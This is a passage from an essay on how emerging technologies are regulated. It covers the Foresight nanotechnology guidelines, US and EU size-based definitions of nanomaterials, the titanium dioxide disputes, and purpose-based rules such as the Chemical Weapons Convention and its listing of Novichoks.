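Jacobstein also turned the Guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and government, because he had noticed companies and governments using self-assessment in quality programmes. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item, and the maximum totals are 40, 40 and 55 respectively. This was the first version to give each group its own list of duties. The government list, for instance, includes regulating ordinary nanomaterials differently from technologies that might replicate.

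Particles also first appeared in the guidelines in 2004. One item on the industry card calls for fast toxicology studies and special hygiene controls for carbon nanotubes, because workers may inhale or absorb them. Yet the introduction separates molecular nanotechnology from the nanoparticles "used in sunblocks and coatings", and the new item counted for little in the score. A company that made nanotubes and ignored their toxicity, but built no replicators or molecular factories, could fairly give itself full marks on the other seven industry items, which all concern such machines. It would score 35 out of 40, with a zero on the only item about its product.

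### Version 6: three kinds of nanotechnology

Draft version 6 appeared in April 2006, in time for a presentation to a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology. The earlier Guidelines were titled "on Molecular Nanotechnology", but *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) covered the whole field and divided it into three classes: the nanoscale materials already on sale, "productive nanosystems" that would make other things with molecular precision, and replicators.

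Jacobstein accurately described the risks of nanoscale materials. Particles can be inhaled, pass through the skin or cross into the brain, and existing laws might cover them as dust without allowing for how a substance's properties change at this scale. The drafters had seen this gap in the law, but Jacobstein thought it reasonable to assume that regulators would deal with the risks under "new versions or extensions to existing" health and environmental rules.

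The guidelines treat replicators more carefully. Version 6 (2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a machine that contains both the tools and the instructions for copying itself. Version 4 had used the same test for any "self-replicating machine", so a machine that took its instructions from outside, as one of the safeguards recommended, would not count as self-replicating. Version 6 calls such machines non-autonomous replicators and allows them under layers of control for medicine, environmental monitoring and some security work. It keeps autonomous replicators out of manufacturing. Lewis (2009) quotes the scorecard item, which calls for inherently safe designs that need no autonomous replication.

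The definition still does not match the danger exactly. A machine that has its own tools and blueprint but runs on an artificial fuel meets both halves of the definition, although it could not survive outdoors. Jacobstein nonetheless listed dependence on an exotic fuel as a feature of inherently safe designs.

Version 6 is also franker about the limits of rules. Jacobstein wrote that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective might leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. He proposed an "immune system" of machines to detect and disable rogue replicators, but acknowledged that someone might turn it against its owners.

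The history at the end of the draft contains an admission missing from versions 3.7 and 4. The drafters had hoped that research sponsors would adopt the Guidelines, but they recall that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation of industry "made acceptance difficult". Sponsors may have disliked talk of catastrophe or the prospect of being regulated, which a code about particle toxicity would also have raised.

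### The rules beside the products

None of the four main safeguards applies to the products that were actually developed. Sunscreen particles consume nothing, so there is no supply to cut off. Carbon nanotubes receive no instructions and do not reproduce, so they cannot evolve. The lipid particles in mRNA COVID-19 vaccines come closest to the machine the drafters imagined, because they carry instructions, but those instructions are for a viral protein that the patient's own cells make.

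Martine Rothblatt, an attorney who reviewed the Guidelines, drew them as a flowchart that starts by asking whether the technology replicates itself. If it does not, almost anything is allowed, so long as it is healthy for workers and the public and does not threaten national security. She observed that the drafters treated self-replication as unnecessary, uneconomic and therefore unlikely, but gave nearly half of the Guidelines to it. In the cards of version 4, 12 of the 27 items mention self-replication by name. She also doubted that the drafters could have both the detailed rules and the minimal regulation they asked for, since spelling out every case makes a code longer.

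Rothblatt worried that the drafters were poorly equipped for a real disaster, and proposed a treaty body with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicators. Lewis started from the same imbalance but concluded that replicators deserved less attention. He called accidental runaway replication a "red herring" that specialists had recognised as such by 1988, and argued that the true counterpart of recombinant DNA in 1975 was the nanomaterials already in wide commercial use. His criticism carries some weight because it came from inside the movement. The firm that maintained Foresight's website bore his name, and he still expected self-replicating manufacturing to arrive one day, though he thought weapons, surveillance and lost jobs would then matter more than escaped machines.

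A code about replicators alone would have been reasonable, since a code need not cover every hazard. The emphasis on replicators was a fault because the drafters titled the document as guidance for nanotechnology as a whole.

### What Congress asked and what it heard back

The Guidelines had a small influence on the law. Papers for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society cited Joy's fear of intelligent, self-replicating robots, and added that many experts considered it science fiction. Freitas and Merkle recount that in April 2003 Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified to the House Science Committee and then advised on amendments. One amendment, which drew some of its wording from the Guidelines, called for a study of whether the country needed standards for safe nanotechnology, including for self-replicating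 machines and their release into nature.

In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress kept most of this. It ordered two one-time studies from the National Research Council, through which the US national academies advise the government. One was to determine whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing. The other was to assess the need for standards, guidelines or strategies on self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, and the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and develop artificial intelligence. Congress dropped only one subject from the House list, the distribution of molecular manufacturing.

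Supporters of molecular manufacturing read the Act as a defeat. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) complained that it called for a study of self-assembly and left out their subject. Freitas and Merkle wrongly reported that only the self-assembly study had survived, but the next clause calls for a study of replicators. Their complaint about the wording was better founded, because self-assembly needs no assembler and industry already relied on it. In self-assembly, molecules settle into a pattern by themselves, as water does when it freezes into ice crystals.

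The committee reproduced the clause on replicators in its *Statement of Task* but set the more distant subjects aside. In the preface to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the members wrote that assessing standards for "more futuristic aspects" of nanotechnology would be "premature and speculative at best". They chose to address "real risks rather than perceived risks", meaning risks to health, safety and the environment. They found some evidence that engineered nanomaterials could harm laboratory animals, but too little data to say how large the risk was. They recommended much more research, with precautions in the meantime.

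The committee's response was sound on particles, but it did not answer Congress, which had asked whether standards were needed. The committee could have replied that they were not, or that they would be once certain experiments succeeded. Its way of setting aside futuristic subjects was also crude. Its example of such a subject was the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. Developers now train AI models on computer chips with parts a few nanometres thick, so the committee had used the same sentence to set aside both replicators and a subject that did arrive.

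The National Research Council's chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that self-assembly works for manufacturing materials and simple devices but fails for complicated ones, because it cannot correct errors. If each part has a small chance *e* of going wrong, a device with *n* parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − e)^n. At one error in a million, a device of a thousand parts almost always works, and one of ten million parts works about once in 22,000 attempts.

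The committee also considered Drexler's kind of factory, which Congress had not asked about. It found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a system, and asked for experiments to test the key steps. It compared the proposal to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. Only the rockets have been built, so the comparison leaves the outcome open. Christine's post on the Foresight Institute's blog, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, called the verdict "quite good compared to previous reports".

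The request for a study of self-replicating machines is still in the U.S. Code. Congress has since changed the schedule of the review that includes the study from every three years to every four.

### Idle, early or useful elsewhere

A safeguard for a machine that does not exist may be unnecessary if the machine is never built, or early if the machine is still coming. It may also turn out to protect people from something else.

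The best evidence that the Guidelines have nothing to regulate would be a working molecular factory whose machines cannot copy themselves. Research so far points toward such machines. The shortlist from the Foresight Institute's (2023) design workshop included a molecular 3D printer, a "breadboard" for molecules, and assembly with the tip of a scanning microscope, all of which sound like tools that people would operate. The largest structure that the CBN Nano team has built by mechanical positioning contains 18 carbon atoms, while Drexler estimated that a complete replicator would contain close to 150 million atoms.

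The Guidelines would turn out to have been early if a laboratory made a machine that built one working copy of itself from simple molecules, or if a funder backed a programme with that aim. Engineers could then check whether controls such as a required vitamin or a broadcast signal suited the actual design. There is a case for having ideas ready by then. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) uses the debate over cloning to argue that careful thought gets harder as a technology nears feasibility and tempers rise. But early drafters may be wrong even about whether the technology is feasible. Jacobstein, in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, planned to ask a conference whether the Guidelines were justified in calling self-replicating assemblers theoretically feasible.

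To show that the Guidelines were useful elsewhere, someone would have to find a developer of another self-copying thing, such as an engineered microbe, who adopted a safeguard because of them. A similar safeguard would not be enough evidence. Making machines depend on an artificial vitamin closely resembles the 1975 idea of bacteria that could live only in a laboratory, but in that case the nanotechnologists did the borrowing. The ban on machines that can copy themselves in nature might transfer to other technologies more easily than the devices, because it applies to what a machine can do, whatever it is made of. An engineered bacterium that could breed in a river would break it as clearly as a diamond robot that could do the same.

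On this evidence, the safeguards against replicators seem to have no use yet, but they took only a weekend in Monterey and some years of part-time revision. They would have done serious harm only if they delayed protection from particles. Records of why sponsors declined to endorse the Guidelines could help settle whether that happened. If the same sponsors also rejected codes that dealt only with particles, the replicators were probably not what put them off.

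## Regulating nanomaterials by their size

The Foresight drafters left particles to health and environmental law and assumed that regulators would adapt it. That law sorted substances by composition, so it had no category for a known compound at a new size. According to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011), a 2008 review found that no European Union law mentioned nanomaterials by name, though existing law covered their risks "in principle". Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic nevertheless wrote nanomaterials into their rules over the next decade, and most used particle size as the measure.

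### Why size became the measure

Part of the reason is geometry. For a sphere of diameter *d*,

surface ÷ volume = πd² ÷ (πd³ / 6) = 6 / d.

Gram for gram, particles 50 nanometres (nm) across have 200 times the surface area of grains 10,000 nm across. Reactions with air, water or living tissue happen at the surface, so a compound that reacts slowly as a coarse powder may react quickly as a fine one. Some materials also change their optical or electrical properties abruptly below a certain size.

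Regulators cannot tell from particle size which fine powders are harmful, and in the 2000s toxicologists had tested few of them. The European Commission wanted a criterion that would sort materials before anyone had assessed them. Its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) lists the problems it tried to avoid. A test of "novel property" would be hard to enforce, and what counted as novel would change over time. A test of hazard would defeat the purpose of the category, which was to identify materials whose hazards needed separate assessment. A laboratory can measure size before it knows anything about toxicity. Size is therefore a proxy for the need for closer assessment, much as training compute is in AI law.

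The Commission knew from the start that this proxy was weak. Its scientific advisers told it in 2010 that most people accepted 100 nm as the upper limit but that no scientific evidence supported that value. The later review found that most size-related changes occur between 1 and 100 nm, but that which properties change, and how sharply, depends on the material.

### The same molecule, the same chemical

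In the United States, the difficulty arose over the word "new". Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical, meaning one that is not on the agency's Inventory of substances already in commerce. The Act defines a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity".

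EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains how the agency decided whether two substances had the same molecular identity. Their identities differ if their molecules have different kinds or numbers of atoms, different bonds, or different spatial arrangements of atoms. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, but they count as different chemicals because their atoms are arranged differently. Anatase and brookite, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, are different chemicals for the same reason. Particle size is not a criterion, so anatase in grains of 20 nm is the same chemical as anatase in grains of 2,000 nm.

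A company could therefore switch from coarse to fine powder without notifying anyone, provided the coarse substance was on the Inventory. The EPA gave carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, which had no bulk counterpart with the same structure, as examples of substances that could be new. But once a new substance joined the Inventory in one size, the listing covered every other size. If one firm notified the agency about a coarse powder and the powder was listed, a competitor could make a nanoscale version without giving notice.

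The EPA's reading fits the statute, and the agency added that it could still consider a substance's physical form when judging its risk. But a regulator must know that a form exists before it can judge it. In analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, said the agency could not even identify which substances were nanomaterials. He wanted it to use its power over significant new uses of existing chemicals. His colleague Andrew Maynard objected that structures with the same molecular identity can behave differently. The EPA did use that power in some cases, including a 2011 rule on two substances based on rutile, another crystal form of titanium dioxide.

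The EPA first asked companies to report voluntarily. A binding rule followed in January 2017, "after over a decade of effort", in the words of Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Promulgates Final TSCA Reporting and Recordkeeping Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017), a law firm's summary. The rule applies to a chemical substance that meets all of these conditions:

1. It is solid at 25 °C and normal atmospheric pressure.
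2. Some of its particles, or the clusters they form, measure 1 to 100 nm in at least one dimension.
3. The maker produces or processes it to show one or more unique and novel properties.
4. Particles in that size range make up at least 1 percent of its weight.

Manufacturers and processors must report each distinct form once, whatever the quantity, and must report new forms before production begins. The current rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, covers details such as chemical identity and particle size, but only so far as the company knows them or can reasonably find them out. A firm that had never tested its powder would therefore have little to report about toxicity. The rule did not change the 2008 position that a nanoscale form of a listed chemical is an existing chemical.

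Regulators now receive few reports about nanomaterials. Nanotechnology Now's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*, a column from July 2026, mentions one notification between June 2024 and May 2025, for a multi-walled carbon nanotube. Companies may have few new forms to declare, or they may not be declaring them, and the count alone doesn't show which.

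### Half the particles

The European Union's 2011 definition of a nanomaterial covers natural and accidental materials as well as manufactured ones. A material qualifies if it contains particles and at least half of them, by number, measure 1 to 100 nm in one or more dimensions. Particles in clumps count individually. The Commission stated that the definition should rest on size alone, "without regard to hazard or risk".

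The 50 percent threshold was a policy choice. The scientific advisers had proposed a statistical test with a threshold of 0.15 percent of particles, but the Commission judged that so many ordinary materials would meet it that the category would be useless for regulation. The Commission allowed lawmakers to set the threshold as low as 1 percent where health, the environment or competitiveness justified it.

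Counting particles and weighing them give very different answers. Take powder A, made of 100 spheres of the same substance, 60 of them 50 nm across and 40 of them 500 nm across. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so the small particles' share of the mass is

60 × 50³ ÷ (60 × 50³ + 40 × 500³) = 7.5 million ÷ 5,007.5 million ≈ 0.15 percent.

A powder in which 60 percent of the particles are nanoscale counts as a nanomaterial under the European Commission's definition, even if those particles make up almost none of its weight. The Commission chose to count particles because a few large grains would hide the small ones in a measurement by weight. A single particle one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion 100 nm particles of the same material.

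The count can mislead in the other direction. Powder B has 49 spheres of 50 nm and 51 of 110 nm. It falls one particle short of the European threshold, yet the 50 nm particles make up 8.3 percent of its mass, and a gram of it holds about 55 times as many of them as a gram of powder A. The Commission's review compares thresholds used or proposed elsewhere, and they divide the two powders in every possible way:

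| Threshold for the nanoscale share | Powder A | Powder B |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 50 percent of particles | Included (60 percent) | Excluded (49 percent) |
| EPA reporting rule: 1 percent of weight | Exempt (0.15 percent) | Reportable if made for novel properties (8.3 percent) |
| Australian working definition: 10 percent of particles | Included | Included |
| Chemical industry associations: 10 percent of weight | Excluded | Excluded |

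The European and American rules disagree on both of these powders, in opposite directions. Neither is plainly wrong. If the danger depends on how many small particles a person takes in, powder B deserves attention first. The European count is better at detecting a fine fraction among coarse grains.

The European Commission promised to review the definition by the end of 2014 and finished in June 2022. Industry had complained that the definition included materials with a long record of safe use, and campaigners thought its threshold, half of a material's particles at the nanoscale, was far too high. The Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) kept the threshold and removed the option of setting a lower one, the change that non-governmental organisations opposed most. The Commission argued that the percentage is only for deciding what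 to call a nanomaterial. Regulators may still act on a powder with a smaller share of nanoscale particles.

Two other changes narrowed the definition. The particles must now be solid, and the material must "consist of" them, where the 2011 text said "containing". The 2011 text also named fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-walled carbon nanotubes as special cases, because some are thinner than 1 nm. The new text instead includes any rod, tube or plate that is thinner than 1 nm and longer or wider than 100 nm, whatever its chemical composition, so it can also cover future materials.

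The Commission also added a shortcut that excludes any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. By the formula 6/d, solid spheres have 6 at a diameter of 1,000 nm. Powder A has about 12, so its particles still have to be counted. A mixture of 60 spheres of 50 nm and 40 of 2,000 nm has about 3, so the shortcut would exclude it although 60 percent of its particles are nanoscale. The Commission relied on measurements of a large set of commercial materials, none of which the shortcut wrongly excluded, but it could fail for an unusual powder.

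### Forms of a registered substance

The Commission's definition is a recommendation, so it binds nobody until lawmakers copy it into a law. They copied it into the rules on biocides in 2012 and on medical devices in 2017. Its most important use came in 2018, when the Commission amended the annexes of REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals. REACH requires companies to register any substance they make or import at a tonne or more a year and to supply data on its hazards.

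The amendment introduced the "nanoform", a form of a substance whose particles meet the 2011 test. The nanoform stays part of the registered substance, as it would on the American Inventory. But since 1 January 2020, the company has had to describe the nanoform's size distribution, shape, surface treatment and surface area in the registration, and show that the safety data apply to it. European officials could therefore require information about the form without arguing over whether a fine powder is a new chemical.

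The 2022 revision did not automatically change REACH, because the law contains its own copy of the older wording. Food and cosmetics laws had their own definitions, and officials in both sectors put off aligning them during the long review. The cosmetics definition covers intentionally made materials that are insoluble or persistent, and sunscreen makers in the EU must print "(nano)" after the name of such an ingredient.

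The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose not to define nanomaterials. Its 2014 guidance gives companies two questions to consider. The first is whether they engineered the material or product to have a dimension, or an internal or surface structure, of about 1 to 100 nm. The second is whether they engineered it to show properties or effects that come from its dimensions, even at sizes up to 1,000 nm. A yes to either is a reason to look more closely at safety, effectiveness and quality, and to talk to the agency early.

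The FDA's approach does not stop abruptly at 100 nm, and it covers effects as well as size. It works because FDA officials examine many of the products anyway, especially new drugs, and can judge each one individually. A customs officer or a paint manufacturer with thousands of powders needs a clearer rule. A company can also argue that it never engineered its powder to be fine, which would not help it under the European definition.

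### Nanotubes: the shape matters

Carbon nanotubes are the hardest case for a measure of size, because their danger seems to depend on length. Craig Poland and colleagues (2008) compared them with asbestos in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity in a pilot study*. They injected 50 micrograms of material into each mouse's abdominal cavity, whose lining resembles the one around the lungs where asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer. Some mice received long, straight, multi-walled nanotubes, and others received short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres, or carbon black, a fine soot.

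After one day the team counted inflammatory cells washed out of the cavity, and after seven days it examined the diaphragm for granulomas, small knots of immune cells that form around material the body cannot clear. The long nanotubes and long asbestos produced inflammation and granulomas, while the short asbestos, tangled nanotubes and carbon black had little effect. The researchers proposed that scavenger cells try to swallow the fibres, fail when a fibre is longer than the cell, at around 20 micrometres, and then release substances that damage surrounding tissue.

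The study was small and lasted a week, too short for any of the mice to develop cancer. Because the team put the fibres directly into the body, the study could not show whether workers would breathe in enough long tubes to be harmed. Its comparison of long and short fibres is still strong evidence that shape matters, since both were made of much the same carbon. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one variety of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest.

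The European definition classifies a fibre by its narrowest dimension, so a long needle and a short tube of the same width belong to the same class. This class is useful for deciding which materials need study because it includes the dangerous tubes, but it describes the danger poorly. The REACH amendment partly addresses this by requiring companies to report shape as well as size.

### Titanium dioxide: unsafe below the threshold

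Food-grade titanium dioxide, or E171, is a white pigment that manufacturers used in sweets, icing and chewing gum. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority found that nanoscale particles made up less than 3.2 percent of it by mass and raised no concern about cancer or genetic damage. By 2021 its experts were measuring the nanoscale share by number of particles, and Younes, Aquilina and colleagues (2021) reported in *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* that fewer than half of the particles were smaller than 100 nm, so E171 was not a nanomaterial under the European Commission's definition.

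When the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the food additive E171 (titanium dioxide), its experts included studies of nanoparticles even though less than half of the additive's particles were nanoscale. The authority had widened its guidance in 2018 to cover such materials, so that the 50 percent threshold would not prevent an assessment. The experts found that the particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, and they could not identify a size above which this risk disappeared. Because they could not rule out harm, they concluded that E171 could no longer be considered safe as an additive.

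The evidence was mixed. Animals that ate up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day showed no damage to their organs or fertility. The body absorbs very little of the pigment, probably no more than 0.5 percent in mice, but what it absorbs stays for a long time, with an estimated half-life of 200 to 450 days. If intake is steady, the amount in the body levels off at

daily intake × 0.005 × half-life ÷ 0.693,

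which comes to roughly one and a half to three days' worth of the pigment eaten. That is a small amount, but someone who stopped eating it would still hold half of it most of a year later.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022) banned the pigment titanium dioxide (E171) from food in February 2022, though manufacturers could keep selling newly made food under the old rules until 7 August. EU food law lets the Commission ban an additive without proof of harm if it cannot confirm that the additive is safe. Medicines were exempted because the European Medicines Agency warned that replacing the pigment would almost certainly cause shortages. The exemption still stood in November 2025, according to *Use of titanium dioxide in medicinal products* (2025) by Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator.

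A separate dispute over titanium dioxide concerned powder that workers might inhale, not the food ban. In 2019 the Commission labelled the substance a suspected carcinogen by inhalation when sold as a powder containing at least 1 percent particles of 10 micrometres or less, a size limit a hundred times larger than the one for nanomaterials. Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the label in November 2022. France and the Commission appealed and lost on 1 August 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

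The judges found that the EU's risk assessment committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed a key study. One question was the density of clumped particles, because a clump contains gaps and so fills more of a lung than a solid grain of the same weight. The Court of Justice also held that the lower court had gone too far by deciding the right density itself, which was a matter for scientists. The ruling left open whether the powder causes cancer. The campaign group foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* called the result contradictory and warned that industry would bring more such cases.

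The two disputes reached opposite results largely because the laws require evidence of safety for an additive, but evidence of danger that can withstand a court challenge for a cancer label. The 50 percent threshold did not decide the outcome in either case.

### Vaccine particles and chips

The lipid particles in mRNA vaccines are close to the 100 nm upper limit for nanomaterials, so some batches or particles could fall within the range and others outside it. In practice the limit did not matter. The American chemicals law exempts drugs, and the EPA's reporting rule covers only solids. In Europe, the 2011 recommendation set medicines apart, and the 2022 version excludes non-solid particles because their dimensions keep changing. Medicines regulators judged the vaccines as whole products, using trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, which gave them far more information than a particle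 count would have.

The French health and safety agency ANSES (2023) thinks the 2022 definition is a step backwards because it leaves out lipid particles and similar carriers. It also objects that terms such as "solid" have no agreed meaning. *To be or not to be a nanomaterial* (2022), an independent analysis of more than 130 comments on the draft, found instead that the phrase "solid particles" made the definition clearer. Leaving out lipid carriers matters little for vaccines, which go through large clinical trials. But companies are also developing these carriers for food supplements and farming, where trials on that scale aren't required, and officials might ask fewer questions about products that fall outside the definition.

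The European definition of a nanomaterial does not cover computer chips, because the Commission excluded large solid products with nanoscale structure inside them. The Commission reasoned that people are more likely to breathe in or swallow loose particles than structures fixed in a block, and that most solids have some nanoscale features on their surface, so a wider definition would include nearly everything.

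The EU's definition of a nanomaterial excludes computer chips, the most valuable nanotechnology on the market and the one with the widest effects on society. This is sensible for a law about toxicity, but the effects of chips come from what people compute with them, which no measurement of particles could track.

### Late, or good enough

Critics say these rules came too late. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol on which officials had waited too long to act. Its chapter on nanotechnology, which Maynard co-wrote, argued that there were already early warnings about some nanomaterials and that governments had yet to fix the weaknesses in their laws, research and risk assessment. Consumer products containing nanomaterials were on sale by 2004, but American companies had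 no binding duty to report nanoscale forms until 2017, and European companies had no duty to describe them under REACH until 2020.

The Commission argued in 2008 that existing law covered the risks in principle. This has held where officials had to approve a product before its sale or could withdraw that approval. The United States treated carbon nanotubes as new chemicals without any rule about size. Ordinary medicines law covered the lipid particles. A routine review of old additives led to the removal of titanium dioxide from food, even though the pigment fell outside the definition of a nanomaterial.

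The reply is weaker for industrial powders that officials had already listed in bulk form. The law could cover a risk from a new form of these powders only if someone told the regulator that the form had changed, and for years nobody was required to. It is hard to say how well the law coped, because companies did not have to collect the data that would show it. Health records cannot settle the matter yet either. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person breathes in asbestos, so workers who handled long nanotubes in the 2000s could still be years away from any sign of harm.

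## Rules that name a purpose instead of a device

A rule based on particle size works only while size identifies the right things to regulate. Lawmakers can instead write a rule around what people do with a technology, without describing the technology itself. Such a rule should still apply when the technology changes form, because it doesn't specify one. Governments have tried this with poison gas, missile defence, aerial bombing and new crops, with uneven results.

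### One park, three rules

In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard list four rules a town could pass to make a park safer: no AK-47s, no guns, no weapons, or no activities that might hurt others. Each rule covers more than the one before and leaves more to interpretation.

The bans on AK-47s and on guns are technology-specific, because they name a device or a class of devices. The ban on harmful activities is technology-neutral, because it refers only to an effect. It would therefore cover a crossbow, or a bladed drone first built after the council voted.

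A purpose-based rule for the same park would forbid bringing in any object in order to hurt someone. Like the ban on activities that might hurt others, it names no device, but it depends on what the person intends. It would allow a family to bring a picnic knife but forbid a man to bring the same knife to a fight. The gun ban would allow both, and the activity ban could be read to forbid even the picnic.

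Lawyers use "technology neutrality" to mean several different things, as Reed (2007) found in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*. Some people want a law that does not favour one product over its competitors. Others want a law that lasts, which is the aim that matters when a technology changes form.

### The argument for neutral words

The argument that neutral wording lasts runs as follows:

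1. A rule that names a device covers a harm only while people cause it with that device.
2. People will find other devices, and legislatures are slow to amend their laws.
3. So a rule that names a device will develop gaps.
4. A harm matters just as much whichever device causes it.
5. Lawmakers should therefore name the harm or the function and leave the device out.

Few people dispute the first two steps, but the fourth is weaker than it looks. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), objects that technology-neutral laws often treat technologies alike when the differences between them matter. His field is surveillance, and one of his examples is the pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials. Until 2001 the American statute covered only devices attached to a telephone line. Congress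 then rewrote it to cover all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which extended it to the internet.

Police can get a pen register order much more easily than a wiretap order. Congress had accepted this easier standard for telephone numbers, which show whom a person called. Because the new wording was general, the standard now also applied to website addresses, which can reveal much more, such as what a person was reading about.

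Ohm also disputes that gaps are always bad. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the National Security Agency faced significant hurdles to intercept a foreigner's call if it travelled by fibre-optic cable and almost none if it went by satellite. The director of national intelligence told Congress that this distinction tied the nation's security to "a snapshot of outdated technology". Congress removed it for foreign targets, temporarily in 2007 and then by a new act in 2008. Ohm thinks the old wording was useful because it obliged the executive to go back to Congress when the technology changed, an effect he calls a "technology sunset".

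The episode only partly supports him. Officials did go to Congress, but by then newspapers had revealed that the agency had been intercepting some international communications without the court orders the Act required. A government returns to the legislature over an outdated rule only if it obeys the rule in the meantime.

Using neutral wording to close gaps has a further problem, which the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) explains with car brakes in *Recurring Dilemmas*. Suppose a law requires every new vehicle to have anti-lock brakes. A fairer law would require every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, by whatever means. But someone may then invent a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. That car would serve the goal of saving lives but still break the law. The drafter can keep making the goal more general,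 but each version could exclude some future invention until the law reads "All must act so as to preserve human life". That wording would never go out of date, but car makers could not use it to work out what to build.

Wording that looks neutral can also contain an unnoticed assumption. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) describes how a law rests on a setting that lawmakers had in mind, which a change in technology can upset. Crootof and Ard give the example of a rule that every truck must make regular rest stops. The rule applies to any truck but assumes a driver who needs sleep, so it makes little sense for a truck that drives itself.

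Rules written in general terms are also harder to follow. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that a company can easily understand an order to install a specific component, while a performance standard may leave it unsure which equipment would pass. Small companies have the most trouble. Some regulators therefore add examples of technologies that comply.

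The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops sees a trade-off between wording that lasts and wording that people can rely on now. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), he recommends combining abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. Bennett Moses would have the legislature set the most general goal that still works in practice and leave the details to an agency, which can change them faster. Neither rejects technology-neutral wording, but both deny that it is enough on its own.

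### Chemical weapons: a purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines an abstract rule with concrete ones in the way Koops recommends. Its abstract part, usually called the general purpose criterion, defines a chemical weapon by asking three questions:

1. Is the substance a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one? Any chemical counts if its action on living things can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm.
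2. Does the holder intend it for a purpose that the treaty permits, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack?
3. Do the types and quantities fit that purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as printed on the legal reference site Lewik, exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this objective test guards against abuse of the test of intent. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but an army unit that fills shells with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty, concluded that attackers in Syria used chlorine as a weapon, although it is on none of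 the treaty's lists.

The lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must watch. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) states that a chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when it took effect in 1997. Making them as weapons after that still broke the treaty, although a laboratory that made a small amount had no duty to declare it. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

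In March 2018 someone used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. States could call the attack a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention without first amending it. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, the convention's strictest list, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected at first but agreed after the other states accepted its proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

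The member states approved both proposals on 27 November 2019. The proposals added five families of compounds to the list, the first additions since 1997 according to Chemistry World. The change took effect on 7 June 2020. The weapons were already illegal, so the practical gain was in oversight. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the declarations and inspections that follow from the listing. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who attended the meeting, told reporters that the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals", according to The Wire.

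Ten weeks after the new list took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found in his blood and urine a nerve agent similar to the newly listed Novichoks but not itself on the list. The treaty's purpose clause covered the substance at once, which a list alone would not have done. But the clause did not deter the poisoner, and no declaration or routine inspection had revealed that the substance existed.

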